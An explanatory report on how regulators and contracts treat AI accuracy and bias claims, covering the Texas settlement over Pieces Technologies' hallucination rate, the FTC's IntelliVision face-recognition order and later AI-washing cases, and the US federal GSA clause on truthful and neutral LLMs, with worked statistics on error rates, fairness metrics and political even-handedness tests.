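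The reviewers must also be very accurate. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000, and a reviewer catches every severe error but wrongly flags one sound summary in 1,000. A sample of 300,000 would then produce about 300 false alarms and three real errors. Counting every flag as an error would put the rate at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times too high. Subtracting the expected false alarms would not fix the estimate, because their number typically varies by about 17 either way, far more than the three real errors, so someone would have to examine every flagged summary again.

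Checking summaries takes clinicians a lot of time. Clinical Trials Arena describes a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel in which a trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary. At that pace, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 people working full time for a year. Looking only for severe errors would be quicker, but even at ten minutes a summary it would take 25 people a year.

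The rate in the 2023 announcement, below 0.1%, was much easier to support. A hospital could have checked that promise itself by reviewing about 3,000 summaries and finding no errors, which would take one reviewer about three months at ten minutes per summary. Supporting the forecast of less than one error in a million would have required reviewing 3 million summaries, three times as many as the company had generated at the time.

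### Millions generated, how many reviewed?

Pieces Technologies (2024) reported that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024. That is plenty to sample from, but unchecked summaries provide no evidence about errors.

The company checked some of its output with its SafeRead system, which combines "adversarial AI" (software that looks for mistakes in the summaries) with oversight by board-certified clinicians. If the software decides which summaries the clinicians read, their findings cover only the summaries it found suspicious. The errors the software missed matter most for the advertised rate, and the only way to estimate them is to have people read a random sample of the summaries it passed.

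Counting users' corrections is not a substitute for measuring errors. In the 2023 announcement, the chief medical officer of a Houston hospital pointed to how rarely clinicians edited the summaries. Clinicians may make few edits because the summaries are very accurate, or because they are busy and do not notice the errors. The mammography experiment showed that even specialists can miss errors.

Repeated summaries of the same patient complicate the count further. The first million summaries covered 72,000 patients, or about 14 each, and a mistake in one day's summary may well reappear in the next day's. A cautious tester would check only one summary per patient. Even if all 72,000 were free of errors, they would support only a rate of about 1 in 24,000. At the same ratio, the 5.4 million summaries would have covered about 390,000 patients, so by 2024 the company probably had enough patients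 for the test, if it reviewed most of them.

Software can check far more output than people can. Tortus, which makes an AI tool for writing up medical consultations, reports in *Hardening The Shell* that it ran its hallucination detector on more than 500,000 consultations and flagged unsupported claims in more than 150,000. Tortus says automatic correction cleared all the flagged claims from 81% of those notes, which leaves roughly 6% of all the consultations with at least one. These figures count only what the detector flagged, so calculating an error rate would require measuring how often the detector is wrong, which again means having clinicians read notes.

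### What counts as severe

Pieces was right that the industry has no common severity scale for hallucinations in hospital summaries, which makes it more important for each company to publish its own. Regulators have been catching up too. The *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* from the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, acknowledges that current device rules "were not designed with generative AI in mind".

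Abridge, another maker of clinical AI, has done so. It calls an unsupported claim "major" if most clinicians would agree that, left uncorrected, it would probably harm a patient's care or has a non-trivial chance of leading to substantial harm. Applying this definition still takes judgment, but an outside reviewer could at least try.

Real errors show how people could disagree about which ones to count. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries* lists reviewers' comments on AI summaries of emergency visits. One summary reported a negative HINTS exam as positive. The exam is a set of eye-movement tests that helps tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem. Another summary included a painkiller that a doctor had ordered but the patient never received. A third called a former drinker a former smoker. The reversed exam result could be dangerous, but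 someone who counts only errors that actually hurt a patient might leave it out because a doctor caught it in time.

A hallucination rate depends on which errors count as hallucinations. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rating summaries of simulated primary care records flagged 11 instances of wrong information in the AI summaries but called only one of them a hallucination. In that case, the AI had attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to worsening blood sugar, when the real reason was that the patient tolerated the drug well. The raters also flagged 12 inaccuracies in the summaries that clinicians had written.

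Counting only severe hallucinations may not lower the total very much. Staff at a Japanese hospital found 19 hallucinations in AI-assisted rehabilitation summaries, and *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* classifies ten of them as major because they affected diagnosis or management. Counting only those ten would roughly halve the rate, but a rate of a few percent would still be a thousand times higher than 1 in 100,000 after halving.

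The rate also depends on whether errors are counted per statement or per summary. If a summary contains 20 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements is one per 5,000 summaries.

### What studies of other systems have measured

The published research measures errors on a much coarser scale. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), researchers in San Francisco had physicians assess AI and human summaries of 100 randomly selected hospital stays without telling them which was which. This is a good way to compare AI with doctors, but even if reviewers find no severe errors in 100 summaries, the upper bound on the severe error rate is 3%.

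*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* also covers 100 cases, summarized by the now-old models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Reviewers compared the summaries with the original notes and found that they could be accurate but were prone to hallucinations and omissions. The average error had little potential for harm, but that average is little help in judging Pieces's claim because the claim concerned the rare errors that could do serious damage.

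Error rates can be far higher on specialized material. Researchers fine-tuned small open-source models to extract facts from reports on mechanical thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a blood clot from a brain artery. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* gives hallucination rates of 23–25% for four of them. About 45% of the hallucinations were about which side of the body the vessel was on.

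Stanford University (2026) describes a more recent ten-week hospital pilot in which 11 physicians received AI-written discharge summaries for their patients every morning and could use or ignore them. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), physicians used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges and gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries. Missing details remained the main concern. A hallucination rate may not count omissions, so a summary that fails to mention an allergy could be classed as free of hallucinations.

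None of these studies tested Pieces's software, and most counted errors of every severity, so they cannot show that its figure was wrong. But they give a hospital good reason to ask how the company arrived at a rate so far below what researchers could measure.

### A precise number against a vague claim

An advertised error rate that nobody can support probably misleads a hospital more than a vague phrase like "highly accurate", from which the hospital learns little. "Less than 1 per 100,000" suggests that somebody has counted the errors, and a nurse who believes it has hardly any reason to check a summary against the notes. Over 5.4 million summaries, that rate would mean fewer than 54 severe errors, while a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 5,400.

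A number is easier to challenge, however, because a regulator can ask how the company calculated it. The Assurance requires a definition and a method for every advertised metric, but a company can avoid this requirement by leaving numbers out of its advertising. US federal law closes that gap because it already requires advertisers to have evidence for every factual claim.

The marketing of Pieces's technology has since become vaguer. Smarter Technologies bought the company in September 2025, by which time Pieces's software had produced more than 10 million clinical documents. The buyer combined that software with its own in a product called SmarterNotes, which it advertised as "ensuring every note is accurate, compliant, and optimized for reimbursement". This claim is absolute but contains no metric to define. The Assurance's ban on misrepresenting accuracy might still apply, if the agreement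 binds the new owner.

Texas has also used the same Act against a much larger company. On October 23, 2026, it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). Most of the suit concerns harm to users, particularly children, but the state also alleges that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT*). OpenAI responded that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. No court has ruled on these allegations either. To prove the reliability claim, Texas will have to establish what OpenAI led people to expect of a general chatbot, whereas Pieces had stated a specific rate that Texas could dispute.

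## "Zero gender or racial bias": IntelliVision and the Federal Trade Commission

From late 2018 to early 2024, IntelliVision Technologies, a California company, advertised face recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, alleged that the company had no tests to support the claim. The two sides announced a settlement in December 2024. The FTC received no public comments on it and made it final in January 2025 by a vote of 5–0. IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

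### Four claims

IntelliVision sold its software to manufacturers and other large customers. One product that used it was the 2GIG Edge, a home security system that residents could unlock with their faces. A mistake could lock out a resident or let in a stranger. The FTC's *Complaint* challenged four main claims.

| Claim | What the FTC alleged | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| "Zero gender or racial bias" | The company had no testing to support it | False, misleading or unsubstantiated |
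| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | On one key error rate, the software was outside the top 100 in government tests | False or misleading |
| Trained on "millions of faces" | The company used images of about 100,000 people and made variants of them with software | False or misleading |
| The system "cannot be fooled by a photo or video image" | The company's testing was too weak for an unqualified claim | False, misleading or unsubstantiated |

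The government tests came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which measures face recognition algorithms and publishes the results. IntelliVision had submitted algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023. According to the FTC, the published results showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* points out that the company did have test results on bias, but they undercut its claim of zero bias. The same article mentions somewhat better rankings, 74th and 95th, in two categories of a separate NIST test, but these are still hard to reconcile with "one of the highest accuracy rates on the market".

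### Why a true claim can still break the law

The FTC alleged that the company's accuracy and training claims were false or misleading. It alleged that the claims about bias and spoofing (fooling the camera with a picture of someone else's face) were false or misleading, or were "not substantiated at the time" the company made them.

Substantiation is the evidence an advertiser must have before making a factual claim. Suppose a company advertises that its door lock survives 1,000 hours of rain, but has never tested it. A year later it runs the test, and the lock survives. The claim was true, but the company still broke the law by advertising it without evidence, because buyers assume someone has tested a claim that specific.

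This rule makes absolute claims easier to challenge. A buyer enforcing a warranty of no bias has to find a biased result. The FTC can win by showing that the advertiser lacked adequate evidence, and an advertiser claiming zero bias will always lack it.

The evidence an advertiser needs depends on what "bias" means. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the charge but declined to define the word. Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman in 2025, wrote that bias might mean unequal error rates, but could also depend on what the developers intended, how hard they tried to avoid disparities, or whether a disparity reflects a real difference between groups. Because IntelliVision had not said which meaning it intended, he thought it needed evidence for every meaning a reasonable customer might have understood. One of those was equal error rates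 across race and sex, which the NIST results contradicted.

An undefined word in a promise usually helps whoever made the promise, because nobody can show that they broke it. Ferguson's approach reverses this, so advertisers have a good reason to define their terms.

### What the order requires

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans IntelliVision from misrepresenting how accurate its face recognition is, how its performance compares across genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or how well it detects spoofing. The company also may not make any claim about effectiveness, accuracy or lack of bias unless it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support it. Qualified people must run and evaluate the tests objectively, and experts in the field must generally accept that such tests give accurate results.

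IntelliVision must record the dates, methods and results of its tests, along with any information that contradicts them. It must also record how many images it used, how many different people appear in them, and any technique it used to modify them. These details would expose a test set padded with altered copies of the same faces. Twenty versions of one person's photograph give a tester much less information than photographs of 20 people, for the same reason that prompts written from one template are less informative than independent ones.

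The restrictions last 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $51,744. They also cover claims without numbers, so IntelliVision needs tests even to call its software "accurate". Pieces Technologies, by contrast, can avoid the main disclosure duty in its Texas agreement by not advertising a metric. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025) notes that the order defines face recognition broadly enough to include software that infers a person's mood or character.

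The order does not define bias, and it sets no minimum sample size and no maximum difference between groups. This lets testing methods improve over the order's 20 years, but leaves IntelliVision and the FTC to argue about whether a particular test was good enough. The company may also keep selling software that works better for some groups than for others, as long as it doesn't misdescribe it. The FTC had gone further a year earlier in a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which it banned from using face recognition for surveillance for five years over allegations that the chain had failed to prevent harm to consumers.

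### What a face recognition test can show

To check whether two images show the same person, face recognition software typically turns each image into a list of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are. If the similarity score is above a threshold, the software reports a match.

A face recognition system's false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts. Its false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. On a home security panel, a false match lets in a stranger and a false non-match keeps out a resident. Raising the similarity score required for a match reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches, so a supplier can make almost any system look good by reporting only one of the two rates.

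Testers can calculate both rates separately for each group. In its complaint, the FTC cited NIST's finding that many algorithms produce significantly more false matches for West African, East African, East Asian and American Indian faces than for Eastern European ones, and more for women than for men.

Suppose a tester recruits 10,000 people from each of two groups, makes one same-person comparison per person, and finds 100 false non-matches in each group. Both measured rates are 1%, so the measured difference is zero. But each rate is an estimate, and the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000), or about 0.14 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the true rates could differ by nearly 0.3 points either way.

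The supplier could then fairly claim that the two rates differ by less than 0.3 percentage points. Halving that margin requires testing four times as many people, and no sample is large enough to reduce it to zero. Two large groups of people are also very unlikely to have exactly the same error rate, so "zero bias" in this sense is almost certainly false as well as impossible to prove.

A small margin can still hide a large disparity when errors are rare. If the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 2,000 for another, the difference is less than 0.05 percentage points, but the second group's rate is 50 times the first's. A limit on the ratio between false match rates would be more useful, but checking it requires a much larger test, because the tester has to observe enough errors in each group to estimate both rates.

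IntelliVision also claimed to detect faces of "all ethnicities". Supporting that claim requires testing enough people from every ethnic group, and comparing more groups creates more chances of a misleading result. Twenty groups make 190 pairs, so a tester who compares every pair at the 95% confidence level should expect nine or ten apparent differences by chance, even if all the true rates are equal. Statistical corrections address this but widen the margins of error.

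Spoofing is harder to measure because attackers can try new methods. When IntelliVision announced its anti-spoofing feature, one of its vice presidents said it was "inevitable that bad actors will try to fool the system" (Biometric Update, *IntelliVision beefs up its face recognition tech with liveness detection*). The feature worked with ordinary 2D cameras because special 3D cameras were too expensive for most uses. That may well have been a sensible compromise, but the claim that the system "cannot be fooled" did not allow for any compromise.

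Specialist laboratories test products' resistance to spoofing with a fixed set of attacks. iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters* describes six types of attack, with materials costing no more than $30 per fake at the first level and $300 at the second. iBeta allows up to 5% of attacks to succeed in tests with hyper-realistic masks. A supplier that passes can state which attacks its product resisted and how often, but can't guarantee that the product will resist new kinds of mask.

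### When reasonable definitions conflict

Face recognition software could in principle become so accurate that both error rates were close to zero for everyone. A system that predicts what people will do can't become that accurate, because the available data never fully determine their behavior. It therefore faces the conflict in the earlier hiring example, where equal error rates left one group with worse picks than the other. A formula shows how large this disparity must be.

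Take a tool that flags tenants who are likely to miss a rent payment. Three rates describe how well it works within a group:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people who will miss a payment that the tool flags.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who really will miss a payment.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of reliable tenants that the tool wrongly flags.

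The base rate, *p*, is the share of the whole group who will miss a payment. In a group of *N* people, *pN* will miss one, and the tool correctly flags TPR × *pN* of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. The number of wrong flags is therefore TPR × *pN* × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the number of reliable tenants, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

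The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a version of this formula in 2017, in a study of tools that predict reoffending. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose that PPV and TPR are both 0.8 in each group, and that the base rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The false positive rate is then 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% in group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% in group B. With 100 tenants in each group, the tool wrongly flags ten of the 50 reliable tenants in group A and four of the 80 in group B. The landlord can truthfully say that a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, even though a reliable tenant in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B.

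The landlord could equalize the PPV and the false positive rate instead, but only by letting the true positive rates differ. To have a PPV of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 5% in both groups, the tool would have to catch 80% of the late payers in group B and only 20% of those in group A.

The conflict arises only if the base rates differ and the tool flags some people correctly and others wrongly. Even then, it can be small. With base rates of 20% and 22%, the false positive rates would be 5% and about 5.6%, and a promise to keep the difference below one percentage point would still hold. The base rates may also be unreliable. If landlords report late payments by one group more readily than by the other, the records exaggerate the difference between the groups, and a tool that appears fair when tested against those records may not be fair to the tenants.

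A common reply is that nobody needs all these kinds of equality at once, and that people should choose the measure that suits the use. If flagged people lose their homes, the false positive rate matters most, because it measures how often the tool harms people who did nothing wrong. If flagged people are offered help with rent, the true positive rate matters more, because the people harmed are those the tool misses. New York City's audits of hiring tools use another measure, the rate at which a tool selects people from each group.

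This is good advice for designers, and it makes the conflict manageable in practice. But choosing a measure means judging whose interests count most, and the people disadvantaged by that choice can reasonably object. The supplier must also make a narrower claim than "unbiased", such as "false positive rates differ by less than two percentage points".

Ferguson's reasoning would make the narrower claim a legal requirement. Under his reasoning, an advertiser must have evidence for every reasonable meaning of "unbiased". If two of those meanings cannot both be true of its product, it cannot use the word without defining it, however much testing it does. Ferguson was explaining one commissioner's vote, however, and a court might read an advertisement more generously.

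### The FTC's later cases

The FTC used the same approach in 2025 against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company advertised more than 98% accuracy on all types of AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that the model had been built to classify academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy. On non-academic AI-generated text, the tool was right about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

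A company could support a claim of 98% accuracy, unlike one of "zero bias", but it would have to test the tool on the kinds of text its customers submit. It would also have to report separately how often the tool is right about AI text and how often it is right about human text, because a tool that labels everything "human" is 98% accurate on a collection in which people wrote 98% of the texts.

The FTC voted 3–0 in August 2025 to approve the final Workado order. Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, and must email eligible customers about the settlement. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. Posting this description would help customers more than IntelliVision's duty to keep records, which IntelliVision has to show only to the FTC.

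In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing assistant could draft customer reviews. The order had banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that the agency's complaint had not described a violation of the law, since it had not alleged that anyone published a fake review written with the tool. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the first result of a White House instruction to review all FTC orders for undue burdens on AI innovation.

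The decision to set aside the Rytr order probably doesn't threaten the IntelliVision order, because the Rytr case was about what customers might do with a product, not about a company's claims for its own product, as in IntelliVision's case. The FTC wrote in the Rytr decision that it would continue to hold companies accountable if they deceive consumers about what their AI can do. As of January 2026, the FTC's case page, *In the Matter of Intellivision Technologies Corp*, mentioned no reopening.

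The FTC has kept bringing such cases. In May 2026 it announced settlements with Cox Media Group and two other marketing firms over "Active Listening", a service that supposedly used AI to pick up conversations from people's smart devices and target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the firms had lied about this ability. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026) reports that the FTC also said the service would have been illegal even if it had worked. The FTC (2026) made the orders final in August, and the three firms must pay $930,000 in total.

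DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts this action as the agency's thirteenth case since 2024 over exaggerated AI claims. Seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses, as IntelliVision's mostly were. The advertising industry's watchdog, the National Advertising Division, has also challenged AI claims. Holland & Knight (2026) lists among its recurring concerns productivity claims based on users' impressions instead of measurements.

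In July 2026, the FTC also addressed accuracy in a proposed policy statement, which warned companies that they may deceive consumers if they alter AI outputs to comply with state laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

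## Truthful and neutral outputs: the US federal contract clause

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only LLMs that are truthful and politically neutral. The General Services Administration (GSA) took fourteen months and two drafts to turn that order into a standard contract clause. The resulting clause requires contractors only to make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and omits most of the earlier wording on neutrality. But the government kept the right to test models for ideological content and to stop using them at any time.

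### The order and the memo

Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", criticizes AI models that put ideology before accuracy. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. The order mostly leaves the private market alone. Its rationale is that the government, as a customer, should not pay for models that sacrifice truth to an agenda.

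The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles", which *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restates for agencies. The first is that LLMs "shall be truthful" when users ask for facts or analysis and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is that they shall be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

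One false answer breaks the "shall be truthful" clause, and every current model gives false answers. The ban on intentional encoding is easier to keep because it concerns what developers do. An investigator could look for evidence of intent in training instructions and internal messages. If a model leaned toward one party because of the text it learned from, without anyone intending it, the model would not be neutral, but its developer would not have broken the ban.

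The order told the White House budget office to write guidance that took account of technical limitations and let vendors meet part of the neutrality principle through disclosure. The result was Vought's memo, M-26-04, issued in December 2025. It repeats "shall be truthful" but mainly requires agencies to collect documents. Every vendor must supply four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes how the developer trained and tested the product
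- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

Most large developers already publish the first three. An agency that wants more can ask for the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), the types of output safety filters block, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. It can also ask about changes made to comply with foreign regulations. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

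The listed documents don't prove that a model is truthful, but a vendor can supply them all, and an agency can check that it has. The memo also limits when the penalty applies. Agencies should make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment" so that they can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a problem, but a false answer alone would not be enough.

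Calling a requirement material carries a further risk for vendors. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false statement material to a government payment can owe three times the government's losses. A company that promised truthful output while knowing its model's error rate might face this liability.

### Two drafts and a final text

GSA buys for many agencies, so its standard wording reaches a large part of the market. Its first draft, published in March 2026, covered contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" in general, according to GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft also went well beyond bias. It would have let the government use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*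 (2026). MeriTalk reported that the draft's neutrality terms gave diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as examples of the "ideological dogmas" that a system must not favor.

The June draft was narrower and gave contractors more protection, including written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause. But it was stricter on bias, because it required contractors to "ensure" compliance. Jenner & Block describes this as the only area where the obligation grew. GSA dropped the reference to DEI but kept the general ban on favoring ideological dogma.

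The June draft also listed ways a contractor might embed partisan judgments, including "training data selection, fine-tuning" and system prompts (quoted in Venable, 2026). Every developer uses all of these, and each involves judgment. A developer who leaves a racist forum out of the training data, or includes more medical journals than wellness blogs, has made a choice that a critic could call ideological. The ban covered only intentional embedding, but these choices are intentional too. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, warned GSA that the wording could catch good-faith choices about training data.

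GSA announced the final version on September 28, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes its main provisions.

| Stage | Truthfulness | Neutrality | What the vendor owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | LLMs "shall be truthful" | "neutral, nonpartisan tools" | A model that complies |
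| M-26-04, December 2025 | Same | Same | Documents, and bias test results if the agency asks |
| First draft, March 2026 | Must be truthful and prioritize historical accuracy | "neutral, nonpartisan tool", with DEI as an example of dogma | "commercial efforts to ensure" compliance |
| Second draft, June 2026 | Same | Same, without the DEI example and with a list of forbidden methods | To "ensure" compliance |
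| Final clause, in force October 2026 | Prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" | Principle removed | "reasonable efforts" |

The contractor must now use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the LLM to answer factual questions with those priorities. The duty no longer includes the word "truthful", and "historical accuracy" is now "accuracy".

The editing left the sentence ambiguous. After the list of priorities, it continues "and must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second "must" could create a separate duty that "reasonable efforts" does not qualify. A contractor would then break the clause whenever its model answered a disputed question too confidently, which models often do. The milder reading, that "reasonable efforts" covers this duty too, seems more likely because GSA was clearly trying to soften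 the sentence, but a careful contractor would ask GSA to confirm it in writing.

The clause is a class deviation, a change that GSA can apply to its own contracts before it amends the regulation. Such changes last until GSA rescinds them or writes them into the regulation after public comment (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). GSA does not publish marked-up comparisons of the old and new text, and Koses encourages readers to use AI tools to compare the two.

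### What the government can still demand

The softer promise covers fewer products than the first draft would have. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government buys an LLM, or a product in which an LLM is a material feature, and government data passes through it. It does not apply to a chatbot that a contractor's staff use only internally. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a vendor cannot cancel it with a standard disclaimer.

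The government may run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", as Will reports. It may also suspend use of the model "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only for performance problems, and only until the contractor had dealt with them. The March draft would have let the government test for bias and truthfulness without disclosing its methods, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026).

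A contractor could make every reasonable effort, fail a test whose criteria it had no part in setting, and still have its model switched off. The "reasonable efforts" wording helps the contractor in a dispute over whether it broke the contract, which matters because termination for cause can be expensive. The clause caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning (removing the system) at 25% of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

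The power to suspend may change less than it seems to. Federal agencies can already end most contracts for convenience, without alleging fault, and no customer has to keep using a product it distrusts. But a suspension for ideological content hurts a vendor's reputation more than a termination for convenience, and other agencies may then suspend the vendor too.

Contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, and they have seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases bias in the outputs, weakens safeguards or makes the outputs less truthful. A contractor can't know whether an update has increased bias unless it measured bias before and after, but the clause does not state this or specify a measure.

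Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, points out that contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, even though GSA deleted the list of principles from the clause. Contractors have to look up the principles in the executive order or in M-26-04, a memo that expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### Who objected, and why

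GSA officials said at a public listening session in July that they wanted a clause to protect the public's data while letting agencies adopt AI quickly and confidently, according to Alston & Bird. These are sensible aims. An agency that uses a chatbot to explain tax rules or veterans' benefits also has good reason to insist that the answers be accurate and nonpartisan. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that "we very much do want to evaluate them for bias".

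McSherry objected to the undefined terms. The phrase "unsolicited ideological content" appears in the same sentence as bias, and McSherry said it "could mean very different things to different people". According to Alston & Bird, critics of the first draft had similarly objected that it lacked objective standards for unbiased AI.

GSA fixed this kind of problem elsewhere in the clause. The June draft protected "government usage context", roughly what a vendor could learn about the government from how it uses AI, but didn't define the phrase. An article in Lawfare criticized the omission. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, proposed a three-part test at the listening session, and the final clause contains a definition much like it. None of the new definitions that Wiley lists concerns ideological content.

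Vendors argued that they could not do what the June draft required. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections to the draft, including to its unbiased AI principles. BSA, which represents software companies, asked GSA to limit the duty to "commercially reasonable efforts" and argued that companies that merely provide access to someone else's LLM would probably be unable to comply. This seems right, because a reseller can't see how the developer chose the training data or promise that the developer had no partisan purpose. Vought had already recognized the problem and told agencies to expect less information from sellers further from the developer.

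Tillipman greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah" and said the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Tillipman added that GSA had limited freedom, because the executive order still binds it.

Civil liberties groups worried more about political misuse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology raised the principles as a key concern in a joint letter. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final version leaves much less room for "political weaponization", but warns that even "accuracy" and "objectivity" could be "broadly interpreted" by an administration with an agenda, and that an official might still try to coerce a vendor.

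Replacing "ensure" with "reasonable efforts" answers the vendors' objection fairly well but does little to prevent misuse. An official who wants a model to stop describing a politically awkward finding can test for "other factors" and threaten suspension without proving a breach of contract. A published test with a fixed pass mark would make that harder.

### Measuring even-handedness

Vought gives paired prompts on political topics as one example of a bias test. The tester writes two requests that differ only in political direction, such as "argue that voter ID laws are a good idea" and "argue that voter ID laws are a bad idea". The model answers each separately, and a grader compares the two answers using written criteria. The pair fails if one answer is a developed essay and the other is a few cursory bullet points.

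In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of this kind with 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as essays, jokes and analysis. Anthropic used its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the grader. Two Claude models treated 94% and 95% of the pairs even-handedly, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. These models are now old, but the test design is still useful.

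Anthropic reported refusals separately, which matters because a model that refuses both requests has treated them equally. A model can also pass the even-handedness test by writing two equally one-sided essays. Anthropic also counted how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%, though their even-handedness scores were almost equal.

Anthropic used its own model, Sonnet 4.5, to grade its rivals' answers, which invites suspicion, so it had other models grade a sample of them. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the sample, while human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time. The models are consistent graders, but they were trained on much of the same text and may share a slant that their grades would not reveal.

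OpenAI used a different design in October 2025. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five prompts per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checked each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the tested model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias.

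That last figure covers all responses, and OpenAI acknowledged that it is low partly because political questions are rare. Most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes and code. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, a rate of 0.01% across all responses could mean that one political answer in ten was biased. An agency buying a chatbot to answer questions about immigration policy would need the rate for political questions alone.

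These tests could support the duty to report increases in bias, but only for fairly large changes. Suppose a model scores 94% for even-handedness before an update and 92% after it, on 1,350 new pairs each time. If all the pairs were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 1.9 percentage points, so the drop would barely be statistically significant. But if each topic had nine pairs with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the margin would be about 2.6 points, and the contractor could not tell whether bias had increased. Using the same prompts both times would help, but the contractor would still have to decide whether a two-point drop is "material".

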